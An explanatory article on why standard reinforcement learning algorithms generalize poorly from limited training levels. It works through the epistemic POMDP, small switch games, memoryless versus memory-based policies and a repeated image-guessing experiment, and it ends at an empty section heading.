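# How standard reinforcement learning algorithms fail when limited training environments leave them uncertain about test conditions

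## What does an agent not know after training on a limited set of environments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Each action affects what the agent faces next. Researchers have used the method to play Atari games and StarCraft II, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in fusion reactors. An agent usually trains in a limited set of environments, perhaps a few hundred game levels or one simulated robot, and often does much worse when people use it elsewhere. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, still describes agents as typically failing to transfer to settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in.

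Part of this loss is common to all learned systems, since a neural network makes mistakes on inputs it has not processed before. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argued that reinforcement learning adds another problem. Standard algorithms look for the best behavior in environments that the agent can learn completely, but the agent lacks that complete knowledge in a new environment.

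Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otter enclosure to feed the otters. It trains in a set of zoos and then works in a new one. It can peek through the habitat windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks the enclosure unambiguously and go straight there. In training, the robot sees the same maps repeatedly and learns to read every one correctly, so using the map always works. An algorithm that searches for the highest-scoring behavior in training therefore learns to use the map.

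Suppose the robot is given a map it has never seen. Let q be the share of new zoos in which it reads the map correctly, and score 1 for finding the otters and 0 for failing. Following the map then scores q on average and peeking scores 0.95, so peeking is better whenever q is below 0.95. A robot that reads the map correctly in 90 out of 100 new zoos has respectable image recognition, but if it follows the map, it still finds the otters less often than a robot that peeks. The training scores don't reveal this problem, because the robot always reads the map correctly in the training zoos.

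A robot that could tell which maps it reads reliably would beat both strategies. Suppose it reads 80% of new maps without error, recognizes which ones those are, and peeks in the remaining zoos. It then finds the otters in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 99% of cases. But recognizing which maps it can read earns no extra reward in the training zoos, where the robot can read every map, so training doesn't encourage this ability. The zoo is a thought experiment, and the 95% is an assumption. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents are in the zookeeper's position, and describing those experiments requires some terminology.

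### Policies, returns and levels

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation. A policy is deterministic if it always gives the same action for the same input; otherwise it assigns probabilities to the actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one attempt at a game level, and the return is the total reward of an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor gamma (γ) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gets a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner.

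The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each starting state, and rules that give the reward and the next-state probabilities for each state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A classical theorem shows that when the agent can see the state of an MDP, some deterministic, memoryless policy does as well as any other policy, so the agent gains nothing by remembering the past or acting at random.

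Standard algorithms rely on this result. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return from taking each action in a given state and then acting optimally. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a network that outputs action probabilities, adjusting it in small steps so that actions with better-than-expected results become more probable. A PPO agent can either sample each action from those probabilities (sampled action selection) or always take the most probable one (greedy selection).

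A single MDP cannot represent the difference between old zoos and new ones, so researchers use a contextual MDP. This is a family of related tasks in which the context, such as the identity of the zoo or the game level, stays fixed during each episode and may change between episodes. The agent learns on a limited set of contexts, the training levels, and is tested on held-out levels from the same source.

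Procgen is the most common benchmark in this literature. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built it at OpenAI and introduced it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It has 16 simple video games, each with a program that generates levels from a number called the seed. The seed determines the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel color image and picks one of 15 actions. Within a level, the same actions always lead to the same outcome. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps at the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps at the easy setting, which needs about an eighth of the computation. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the 200 easy levels as the standard protocol. The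 test draws on every level the generator can produce, and the 200 training levels are a tiny fraction of these. Because the games score differently, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return R to (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min) before averaging across games, with constants for each game that roughly bracket the possible scores.

Since the same generator makes both sets of levels, a drop in score on the held-out ones cannot be due to a change in the kind of level. Kirk and colleagues measure that drop by the generalization gap, the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. They also warn against relying on the gap alone. An agent that presses buttons at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. An agent that scores 9 in training and 6 on new levels has a gap of 3, but it is still a better player than one that scores 4 on both and has no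 gap. The return on held-out levels therefore matters more than the gap. Interpreting that return also requires the random floor, which is the return that uniformly random play earns on the same levels, measured the same way.

### Hidden facts and facts the agent cannot read

A partially observed MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent does not see everything that determines what happens next. The textbook cases involve limited sensors. Murphy's example is a maze seen from inside, where many places have the same view of a door but each calls for a different move. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), gives the example of an online shop that must choose which product to suggest without seeing the customer's age. The agent can also lack information about the rules of the world rather than its current state. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning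 Under Partial Observability* (2025) distinguishes noisy or blocked views of the state from changes in the dynamics that the agent isn't told about. A heavier load on a robot's arm would be one such change.

Biedenkapp gives a simple example in which the context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An agent that cannot see the context cannot know which action is right on its first move, however long it has trained.

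The zookeeper robot can see the map, which shows where the otters are, but it has not learned to turn the image into a location. A robot with the same camera and many thousands more training zoos would look at the same map and walk to the right door. A better camera would not help. In Biedenkapp's example, a sensor for the context would solve the agent's problem, but more training would not. Uncertainty like the zookeeper's, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data could reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty.

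When the robot has to act, though, the two situations look alike. The otters may be behind any of several doors, the right action depends on which, and the robot cannot tell. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. The task is fully observed in the textbook sense, but it behaves like a POMDP for an agent with limited training.

Papers differ on whether the agent observes the context of a contextual MDP. Murphy treats the context as hidden, while Ghosh and colleagues include it in the state that the agent sees. Kirk and colleagues allow both, but point out that a contextual MDP is an MDP in the strict sense only when the agent observes the context. If the context is hidden, the agent unsurprisingly faces a POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues make the stronger claim that limited training creates partial observability even when nothing is hidden.

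Procgen is close to that clean case. Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to need very little memory, and giving agents several recent frames instead of one hardly changed their scores. But the screen doesn't show the seed, and a single frame doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so some of what an agent doesn't know on a held-out level may be missing from its observations.

### The epistemic POMDP

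Ghosh and colleagues use Bayesian probability to turn the zookeeper's situation into a precise decision problem. Before training, a prior P(M) assigns a probability to each environment M that might be the true one. An "environment" here is an entire contextual MDP. For the zookeeper, it includes every possible zoo, even those not visited, and a fixed meaning for every possible map.

Training then supplies evidence, D, about how the world behaves and what it rewards in the training zoos. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the prior, P(M), to give a posterior, P(M|D), which is proportional to P(D|M) × P(M). This rules out environments that contradict the evidence. Because the evidence covers only some zoos, there are usually many environments left that match in those zoos but differ in others.

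The epistemic POMDP is defined using this posterior. At the start of each episode, one environment M is drawn at random from P(M|D) and stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s, the current state within the environment. The reward and the next s follow the rules of M. The policy with the highest expected return in this POMDP is the Bayes-optimal policy.

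M represents how the levels outside the training set work, which is hidden from the agent, and not the level itself, which the agent can see. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a plain-language version of the paper, illustrates this with a game in which the agent must guess the label of an image. There, each M is a complete labeling of all images that agrees with the training labels. If all these labelings give the same answer for the current image, nothing relevant is hidden and the agent can give that answer. If they differ, the agent needs a strategy that does well on average across them. The degree of partial observability therefore varies from one image to the next, or in the zookeeper's case from one map to the next.

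The repeated drawing, too, is only a way of representing the agent's ignorance of the environment. There is one true environment, and the meaning of zoo maps in it does not change every morning.

### Why return in this game equals expected return at test time

The construction earns its keep through a short theorem. For any policy π,

J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ].

The left side is the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return in the true, unknown environment, given the training evidence D. Under that evidence, the probability that M is the true environment is P(M|D), so the right side is the average of J_M(π) weighted by the posterior. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP starts by drawing M from that posterior and then runs π in it, so the left side is the same average. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore has the highest expected test return of any policy.

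The zookeeper's arithmetic is a special case. Peeking earns 0.95 in every environment consistent with the evidence, so its average is 0.95. Following one reading of a new map earns 1 in the environments where that reading is correct and 0 in the rest, so its average is the posterior probability that the reading is correct. The average of that probability over new maps is the q in the earlier comparison.

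The theorem assumes that the true environment is drawn from the prior, which means the probabilities used in the calculation must be right. Suppose the prior puts 99% on new zoos using the same map symbols as old ones, but the people who run new zoos like to invent their own. The calculation will then overestimate the map's reliability, and the policy it identifies as optimal may do badly in practice. Even with a correct prior, the equality holds only on average over all the worlds that could have produced the evidence, so a Bayes-optimal agent can still be unlucky in the actual world.

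The other condition is that performance means the return of a test episode. Every reward counts from the first step, and the agent carries nothing over between test episodes. Within an episode, it may remember what has happened and change its behavior.

This result identifies the problem that an agent has to solve to generalize well, but it follows so directly from definitions that it cannot show that any actual agent fails. It also lets researchers apply what they already know about POMDPs. In a POMDP, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best memoryless policy may have to act at random. Standard algorithms treat the training levels as an MDP, so they aim for a deterministic policy without memory. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal for the training evidence but arbitrarily bad in expectation at test time.

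The theorem also provides no practical algorithm. For a Procgen game, the posterior would cover every way the unseen levels might look and behave, and nobody can write down such a distribution. A network trained with PPO has no explicit prior to start from. Murphy calls computing the optimal policy "wildly intractable" even when the rules of a POMDP are fully known. Practical methods must therefore rely on rough approximations of the posterior, such as a handful of separately trained networks.

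### What is new compared with earlier Bayesian reinforcement learning

Most of these ideas were decades old by 2021. Bayesian reinforcement learning already treated an unknown MDP as a POMDP whose hidden part is the MDP itself, and called it a Bayes-adaptive MDP, after work by Michael Duff in 2002. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) treats "epistemic POMDP" and "Bayes-adaptive MDP" as names for the same thing. There is a good mathematical case for this, but the two differ in where the evidence comes from and what counts as success.

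In the older setting, an agent faces one unfamiliar task, learns while it acts, and is judged by the return it accumulates along the way. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) gives the standard form, in which the agent starts with a prior over the dynamics and updates it by Bayes' rule on its own history of states and actions. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) says that an optimal policy in a Bayes-adaptive MDP has to "plan through its own learning". The central difficulty is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. In an example from Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, an online shop can show the advertisement that has sold best so far, or it can try one whose appeal is unknown, which may lead to more sales to later customers.

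Ghosh and colleagues split this process into two stages. The agent first gathers evidence from the training levels and is then scored on a single episode, which changes the value of exploration. If an experiment lowers reward by 1 unit now but raises it by 0.1 in every later episode, it is worth running for an agent with a thousand episodes ahead but not for an agent with one. Thompson sampling, a popular method in the older literature, draws one candidate environment from the posterior and acts for a while as if that candidate were the truth. Over many episodes, its mistakes lose little reward and help it learn. In a single test episode, they reduce the only return that counts, so Ghosh and colleagues expect more cautious, exploitative policies to do better there. Gathering information is still useful when it increases reward before the episode ends, as the zookeeper's peeking does.

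Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, also optimizes average performance over many MDPs. Ni and colleagues distinguish it from the epistemic POMDP by the source of the agent's uncertainty. In meta-reinforcement learning, tasks vary according to a specified distribution, so uncertainty about the current task would remain after any amount of training. The epistemic POMDP has one true environment, and the agent is uncertain only because it has not yet learned enough about it.

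The theorem applies beyond game levels, wherever the training evidence leaves the true environment undetermined. Ghosh and colleagues mention offline reinforcement learning as another example, where the agent learns from recorded data and cannot act in the environment until training is over. Ni and colleagues build their method on this offline setting, using a posterior over environments that match the recordings but differ in what follows actions that the recordings don't include.

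## Why can the best policy for the training environments do badly in new ones?

A zookeeper robot that reads 90% of new maps correctly loses five points in a hundred by trusting its reading instead of peeking. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the loss can be far larger, using two games small enough to solve by hand. In both games, the training evidence leaves two worlds possible, A and B, and the state looks the same to the agent in either one. The games never end and the discount factor is γ = 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

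### A policy that is optimal with 90% probability

The one-switch game has two actions. "Stay" always pays 0. "Switch" pays 1 in world A and −c in world B, and world B has probability ε. Always switching is the best policy in world A, so it is optimal with probability 1 − ε. Its expected return is

(1 − ε) × 1/(1 − γ) − ε × c/(1 − γ) = (1 − (c + 1)ε)/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1 and c = 19, the returns are:

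| Policy | Return in world A (90%) | Return in world B (10%) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 10 | −190 | −10 |
| Choose at random | 5 | −95 | −5 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always switching is the policy most likely to be optimal, but it has the lowest expected return of the three. Random play does better only because it switches half as often. The expected return of always switching is negative whenever c is above 1/ε − 1, which is 9 here. Since c can be any size, a policy can be optimal with 99.9% probability and still have an arbitrarily low expected return.

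An algorithm makes this mistake if it assumes world A is the true one and looks for the best policy there. Ghosh and colleagues argue that standard algorithms do this, because they maximize reward in a single MDP that fits the training evidence. The training scores then include no penalty for switching.

### An action that is optimal in neither world

In the two-switch game, worlds A and B are equally likely and, as before, staying gives a reward of 0. Switch 1 gives 1 in world A and −2 in world B, and switch 2 gives −2 in world A and 1 in world B. An agent that always uses the same switch gets a return of 10 in one world and −20 in the other, for an expected return of −5. Alternating or mixing the switches doesn't help, because each use of either one loses half a point on average. The best memoryless policy is to stay, for a return of 0.

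Yet staying is not optimal in either world, since an agent that knew which world it was in would collect 10 instead. If a designer trains a separate optimal policy for each possible world and then blends them, the blended policy will therefore never stay, even though staying is the right action when the agent doesn't know which world it is in. Peeking is also suboptimal in any particular zoo, because the zookeeper would do better by walking straight to the right door.

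An agent that remembers its rewards can do much better than by staying. It tries switch 1 first. In world A it receives 1 and keeps going, for a return of 10. In world B it receives −2, then changes to switch 2 and earns 1 per step, which is worth 9 when discounted to the start, so its return is 7. The average is 8.5. This agent loses only 1.5 points by not knowing which world it is in, while the best memoryless agent loses 10. Memory also helps in the one-switch game. An agent that switches once, and continues only if the reward is positive, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 19 = 7.1.

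Those figures are for an agent that can see its rewards, an ability not included in the formal definition of the epistemic POMDP. In these games, states change the same way in both worlds, so an agent that sees only states has nothing useful to remember, and staying is the best policy with or without memory. In some tasks, the state or the course of the episode reveals the missing information. For example, in an image-guessing task that Ghosh and colleagues use, the agent can infer that a guess was wrong because the episode continues. In other tasks, a designer would have to feed past rewards to the network.

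Even when an agent can see its rewards, trying a switch isn't always worthwhile. Suppose the penalty for trying the wrong switch is L instead of 2. An agent that tries a switch and adapts then has an expected return of (10 + 9 − L)/2, which is negative once L exceeds 19. Beyond that point, an agent with perfect memory should also stay, even though staying is optimal in neither world.

### Why memory helps, and when chance can stand in for it

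Memory helps in the epistemic POMDP because whatever has happened earlier in the episode can be evidence about the hidden environment. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study a setting with the same structure, in which chance picks one of several MDPs for each episode and the agent is not told which. Unlike Ghosh and colleagues, they let the agent see its rewards. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent should update its probability b(m) for each world m by the rule

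new b(m) ∝ b(m) × T_m(s′ | s, a) × R_m(r | s, a),

where T_m and R_m are the probabilities of that next state and that reward in world m. In the two-switch game both worlds start at 1/2 and T_m is the same in each. A reward of 1 after switch 1 has probability 1 in world A and 0 in world B, so a single step settles the question. If the rewards are hidden, the factor R_m drops out and the probabilities stay at 1/2 forever.

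The state s and belief b together contain everything relevant to the next choice, so an agent that tracks both can act deterministically. A memoryless agent cannot track b, so if it is deterministic, it repeats a failed action every time it gets the same observation.

Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors with equal odds, the view doesn't change after a wrong try, and each further try discounts the prize by a factor of 0.9. An agent that always opens the left door has an expected return of 0.5. If it tosses a coin each time, its expected return x satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × x, which gives about 0.91. An agent that remembers its first try gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 on average. Randomness recovers most of the return lost by having no memory because a wrong try only delays the prize. In the two-switch game, randomness only lowers the expected return, because wrong tries carry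 a large penalty and staying carries none.

Researchers knew that random memoryless policies can outperform deterministic ones in POMDPs long before anyone applied this to generalization. Ghosh and colleagues trace the case for such policies to *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), in which Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan objected that nearly all reinforcement learning theory covered only Markov tasks. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) also lists several settings in which random memoryless policies have done better.

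The best policy that uses memory can outperform policies without it, but an algorithm may not find that policy. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) considers a planner who must choose one policy for several possible models. Policies that use the history can in principle earn more reward in this setting. In the paper's numerical tests, however, the leading algorithms for computing history-dependent policies produced worse policies than the paper's own memoryless method.

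### When the uncertainty does no harm

If one policy is optimal in every world that the posterior allows, the agent can follow it without knowing which world it is in. No other policy does better in any of these worlds, so none can do better on average. In the one-switch game, this would happen if switching gave a reward of 0.5 in world B. The agent would still not know which reward to expect, but the same action would be best either way.

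The worlds may otherwise be very different. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of tasks whose transition probabilities at one state differ as much as possible. No agent ever reaches that state from where it starts, so a policy trained on one task earns the same return on all the others.

The one-switch game shows that being optimal in most worlds is not enough, but the average shortfall is bounded. If a policy is optimal with probability 1 − ε, then in the remaining worlds it can fall short by at most the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. On average, it therefore falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy by at most ε times that difference. In world B of the one-switch game the difference is 190, so the limit is 19, and the actual shortfall against the agent with memory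 is 17.1. In a game whose returns always lie between 0 and 10, a policy with a 90% chance of being optimal can fall short by at most 1 point on average. A failure as severe as the one in the one-switch game requires a rare loss that is very large compared with the usual gains.

Even when one policy is optimal in every environment, there may be no algorithm that can find it efficiently. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) constructs families of environments with the same deterministic transitions and similar rewards. Each environment is easy to solve alone, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Yet in the worst case, any algorithm needs exponentially many simulated steps to find a policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's (a linear policy scores actions by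 a weighted sum of their features). The construction hides the shared policy among all possible action sequences, and with two actions and 30 steps there are about a billion of them.

Whether two environments count as similar depends on the length of the episode. If their rewards differ by at most ξ per step, a policy's return over H steps differs by at most Hξ. Over 100 steps, a difference of 0.0001 per step can change the return by at most 0.01, so a policy that is good in one environment is also good in the other. A difference of 0.01 per step, which is 1/H, can add up to 1, the whole range of possible returns. The hard families have per-step differences of about 1/H.

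Malik and colleagues get a positive result by strengthening one condition, so that the shared policy must be near-optimal from every state, including states it would never visit. Their algorithm builds a policy one step at a time by estimating the return still available in each environment after each action, then averaging the estimates. Under the weaker condition, those averages can be misleading, because a high return may be available in every environment after a wrong action, but only to an agent that then acts differently in each one. Under the stronger condition, a single policy can collect nearly all the estimated return in every environment, and the number of steps needed grows only polynomially. The proof covers deterministic environments with shared transitions, and Malik and colleagues describe the result as "several steps removed from the practice of RL".

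### How hard is it to learn a policy for many environments?

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* that for some contextual MDPs, no method can find the optimal policy for each individual environment if the agent can't explore the test environment before its policy is fixed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The proof uses environments that call for opposite actions. In the simplest version, "left" gives a reward of 1 in half of the environments and "right" gives a reward of 1 in the other half. Every fixed policy averages 0.5, while an agent that knew its environment would always get 1. Ye and colleagues show that for some families of environments, this gap is at least 1/2 for any policy, with total reward at most 1.

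This benchmark is stricter than Bayes-optimality. No agent can earn the full 10 in the two-switch game without inside knowledge, so a score below 10 doesn't by itself mean the algorithm failed. The failure that Ghosh and colleagues describe is the additional loss when an agent acts as if it knew the environment, such as by committing to one switch, with an expected return of −5, when staying would give 0.

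Ye and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for average return. To come within δ of the best memoryless policy's average return, their algorithm needs a number of training environments proportional to log(N)/δ², where N is roughly the number of meaningfully different policies. Supervised learning has guarantees of the same form. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many environments, and more flexible policies also require more. For a neural network, under some smoothness conditions, log(N) grows about in proportion to the number of parameters, so the guarantee is of no use for a network with a million parameters and 200 training levels.

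How much training helps an agent also depends on how long it can keep learning afterwards. Ye and colleagues describe a family of environments in which even knowing the distribution exactly reduces the total return lost at test time by at most a factor of 16, as the number of test episodes grows without limit. An agent that starts without this knowledge can learn most of what it needs from the test environment itself if it has enough episodes, but not if it has only one.

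Learning gets much harder if the context is hidden during training as well. Kwon and colleagues prove that with M possible worlds, S states and A actions, some cases require at least on the order of (SA/M)^M/δ² episodes to come within δ of the best return. With 20 states and 5 actions, ignoring δ and constant factors, that is 2,500 episodes for two worlds, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten. The hard cases resemble a combination lock, where one sequence of actions earns a reward in one world and the agent learns nothing from wrong sequences. If the agent is told after each episode which world it was in, a polynomial number of episodes is enough. Designers who train agents on game levels know which level each episode used, so this exponential bound doesn't explain failures on benchmarks such as Procgen.

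Pooling recordings from different environments without labels can remove the same information from offline data. Wang and colleagues prove that the pooled data is indistinguishable from recordings of one "average" environment, in which each real environment is weighted by how often its recordings contain the action in question. Their example has two contexts and three actions. Two of the actions are risky, but each appears in the data only where its reward is 1, so both seem certain to give that reward. The third action appears only where its reward is 0. An agent trained on the pooled data chooses a risky action and gets an average reward of 0, while the third action would have averaged 0.5.

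Even if an algorithm knew every possible world and its probability, the best policy would still be hard to compute. Finding it exactly is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. Approximations often do much better than these worst cases suggest. According to *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, policies from one integer-programming method came within 20% of the optimum on 60% of the problems in a large benchmark.

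Kwon and colleagues also note that if no reward is negative, the best memoryless policy always earns at least 1/M of the best possible return. This guarantee doesn't apply to the two-switch game because it has penalties. Adding 2 to every reward gives 20 for staying and 28.5 for adapting, so the memoryless agent then gets 70% of the best return but is still 8.5 points behind.

### How far the argument reaches

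Ghosh and colleagues prove that posteriors with these properties exist, but not how often real tasks produce them. Changing the numbers can also reverse the conclusion. If the penalty in the one-switch game is 5 instead of 19, always switching has an expected return of 10 × (1 − 6 × 0.1) = 4, which is better than staying. Nobody can write down the posterior for a Procgen game, so we have no value of ε to put into the formula.

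The proofs also apply only loosely to actual algorithms. Many policies can earn the maximum reward on the training levels and behave differently elsewhere, and some may happen to be cautious on unfamiliar levels. The propositions establish that a policy with perfect training scores can be terrible in expectation, but which of those policies a neural network learns depends on its architecture and training, and has to be determined by experiment.

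Part of this problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. If the one-switch game lasts a single step, switching has an expected reward of 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, while staying still gives 0. Any one-time decision where some mistakes are worse than others has this problem, including image classification when rare mistakes do serious harm. Repetition makes the loss ten times larger in the discounted game, but it also gives the agent a chance to learn from its first mistake and stop, which a standard memoryless policy cannot do.

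One way to check whether a family of real tasks has this shape is to measure transfer. Cho and colleagues take the policies that a training procedure produces for one task, run them on another, and record the largest drop in return. In the one-switch game, the return of a policy trained in world A drops from 10 to −190 in world B. A policy trained to stay in world B loses nothing in world A, although it misses the 10 points available there. The method only requires running the policies on both tasks, without a posterior. So far, Cho and colleagues have applied it to a mass on a spring and to CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart.

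## What does an agent do when its first guess is wrong?

The switch games can be solved by hand and involve no neural network. To see the problem in a trained agent, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification, where supervised learning generalizes well, into a task that allows repeated guesses. They used FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, each with one of ten labels such as "coat" or "sandal". In each episode, the agent receives a picture and guesses its label. A correct guess scores 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess scores −1, and the agent must guess again on the same picture, up to a limit of 20 guesses. The undiscounted return is therefore minus the number of wrong guesses.

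The picture determines the label, so nothing is hidden from the agent. If the episode ended after one guess, right or wrong, the task would be ordinary classification.

### Twenty guesses at one picture

Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. DQN learns from a memory buffer of transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. An agent normally fills this buffer by acting, so a bad result could mean that it never tried the right actions. To rule that out, the researchers filled the buffer in advance with every possible transition, covering all ten labels for each picture. The agent therefore had complete information about the training environment, including what happens after a wrong guess.

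If the trained agent's first label for a test picture is right, its return is 0. If the label is wrong, the agent repeats it until the limit and gets −20.

The values that DQN tries to estimate explain this behavior. On a training picture, the right label is worth 0. A wrong label is worth −1, the penalty for a single miss, because the calculation assumes that the agent will act optimally from then on and name the right label next. That value is correct for an agent that knows the answer, but an agent that has misread a new picture can lose 20. The picture stays the same after a miss, so the network's ten estimates stay the same too, and the same label still has the highest estimate.

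Ghosh and colleagues argue that any method that models the task as an MDP will have this problem, even if it builds uncertainty estimates into the MDP. Penalizing labels that the network is uncertain about, for example, may change which label the agent guesses, but it will still guess the same one every time. The argument is most convincing for agents that act greedily. Training pushes a PPO agent toward certainty on the training pictures, but its probabilities on a new picture may remain spread over several labels, and an agent that samples from them will eventually guess a different label.

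Ghosh and colleagues compared DQN with two agents they programmed to recover from a wrong guess in simple ways. One makes the same first guess as DQN and, if it is wrong, picks at random from all ten labels at every later step. The other guesses the label it rates most likely, then the second most likely, and so on. All three did equally well in training, but DQN had a lower return than the other two on the test pictures.

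Suppose an agent's first guess is right on 80% of test pictures. DQN makes 20 wrong guesses on each picture it initially gets wrong, or 4 per picture overall. The agent that switches to random guessing makes about 8.8 on each of those pictures, or 1.8 overall. An agent that eliminates wrong answers makes at most nine, so it averages between 0.2 and 1.8 overall, and close to 0.2 if its second guess is usually right.

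The random variant is the cleaner comparison with DQN because it differs only in what it does after a wrong guess. The elimination agent gets its ranking from a separately trained classifier with the same network design, so part of its advantage could come from better first guesses. Neither agent's response to a wrong guess was learned. The experiment shows that an agent with the same knowledge could behave much better, but not whether a learning algorithm would find that behavior.

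### Why elimination is the best strategy

Let p(y) be the posterior probability that a new picture has label y. An optimal agent never names the same label twice, since a correct label would have ended the episode and a wrong one costs another point. A strategy is therefore just an order in which to try the labels. If label y comes in position T(y) and turns out to be the true one, the agent has made T(y) − 1 wrong guesses, so the expected number is

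Σ p(y) × (T(y) − 1).

Suppose the agent tries a label with probability 0.1 immediately before one with probability 0.3. Swapping them saves a wrong guess in 30% of cases and adds one in 10%, so the expected number of wrong guesses falls by 0.2. Any order that doesn't run from most to least probable has a less probable label immediately before a more probable one, so a swap would improve it. The best order therefore runs from most to least probable. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a standard inequality about sums of products, and their proof also covers discounted rewards.

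Suppose a picture is a T-shirt with probability 36/49 (73%), a coat with probability 9/49 (18%) and a dress with probability 4/49 (8%). Elimination makes no wrong guesses if it is a T-shirt, one if it is a coat and two if it is a dress, for an average of 17/49, or about 0.35. After "T-shirt" fails, the probability of a coat rises from 9/49 to 9/13. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar example to illustrate that an agent can reduce its uncertainty during the test itself. Elimination does this without further training, because the agent only has to remember which labels it has already guessed.

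### The best an agent can do without memory

A memoryless agent can only name each label y with some fixed probability π(y) at every step. If the true label is y, the agent needs 1/π(y) guesses on average, of which the last is correct. With no limit on guesses and no discounting, the expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1.

The agent's goal is to minimize this sum, but its probabilities must add up to 1. Raising π(y) reduces the sum at a rate of p(y)/π(y)². At the optimum this rate must be the same for every label, since otherwise the agent could reduce the sum further by moving probability from one label to another. Hence π(y)² is proportional to p(y), and π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y).

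Eysenbach and Levine had already derived this rule in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), for a more general problem in which the hidden target can be a whole sequence of actions. In the clothing example, the square roots are 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so the agent should say "T-shirt" 6 times in 11, "coat" 3 times and "dress" twice. It then makes (11/7)² − 1, or about 1.47, wrong guesses on average.

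An agent that guesses each label with the probability that it is correct makes as many wrong guesses on average as one that guesses uniformly. Every term p(y)/π(y) then equals 1, so the expected number of wrong guesses is the number of labels minus 1, the same as for uniform guessing. With three labels, both agents average 2 wrong guesses, however confident they are. Matching the probabilities finds likely labels faster, but the extra time it takes to find unlikely ones cancels the gain.

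The table compares the strategies in this example, and the last column shows what happens if the agent gets only one guess.

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses if the game continues | Expected wrong guesses if there is only one guess |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Square-root rule | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Uniform guessing | 2 | 0.67 |
| In proportion to confidence | 2 | 0.42 |
| Always the top label | 5.3 (with a 20-guess limit) | 0.27 |

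An agent that always names the top label is wrong 13 times in 49, and each time it uses up all 20 guesses, so it averages 5.3 wrong guesses. Without the 20-guess limit, that average would be infinite. The middle three figures in the first column assume no limit. Applying the limit would hardly change the square-root and uniform figures, but it would reduce the figure for guessing in proportion to confidence to about 1.8 by cutting short the longest runs of misses.

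The square-root rule also depends more on the network's accuracy than elimination does, because it needs accurate probabilities and elimination needs only the right order. Suppose an overconfident network assigns 98% to the T-shirt, 1.5% to the coat and 0.5% to the dress, when the correct figures are still 73%, 18% and 8%. Elimination does as well as before, but the square-root rule now averages about 3 wrong guesses. An agent that samples labels in proportion to the network's figures averages about 28, with no limit on guesses.

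### Why ordinary classification escapes the problem

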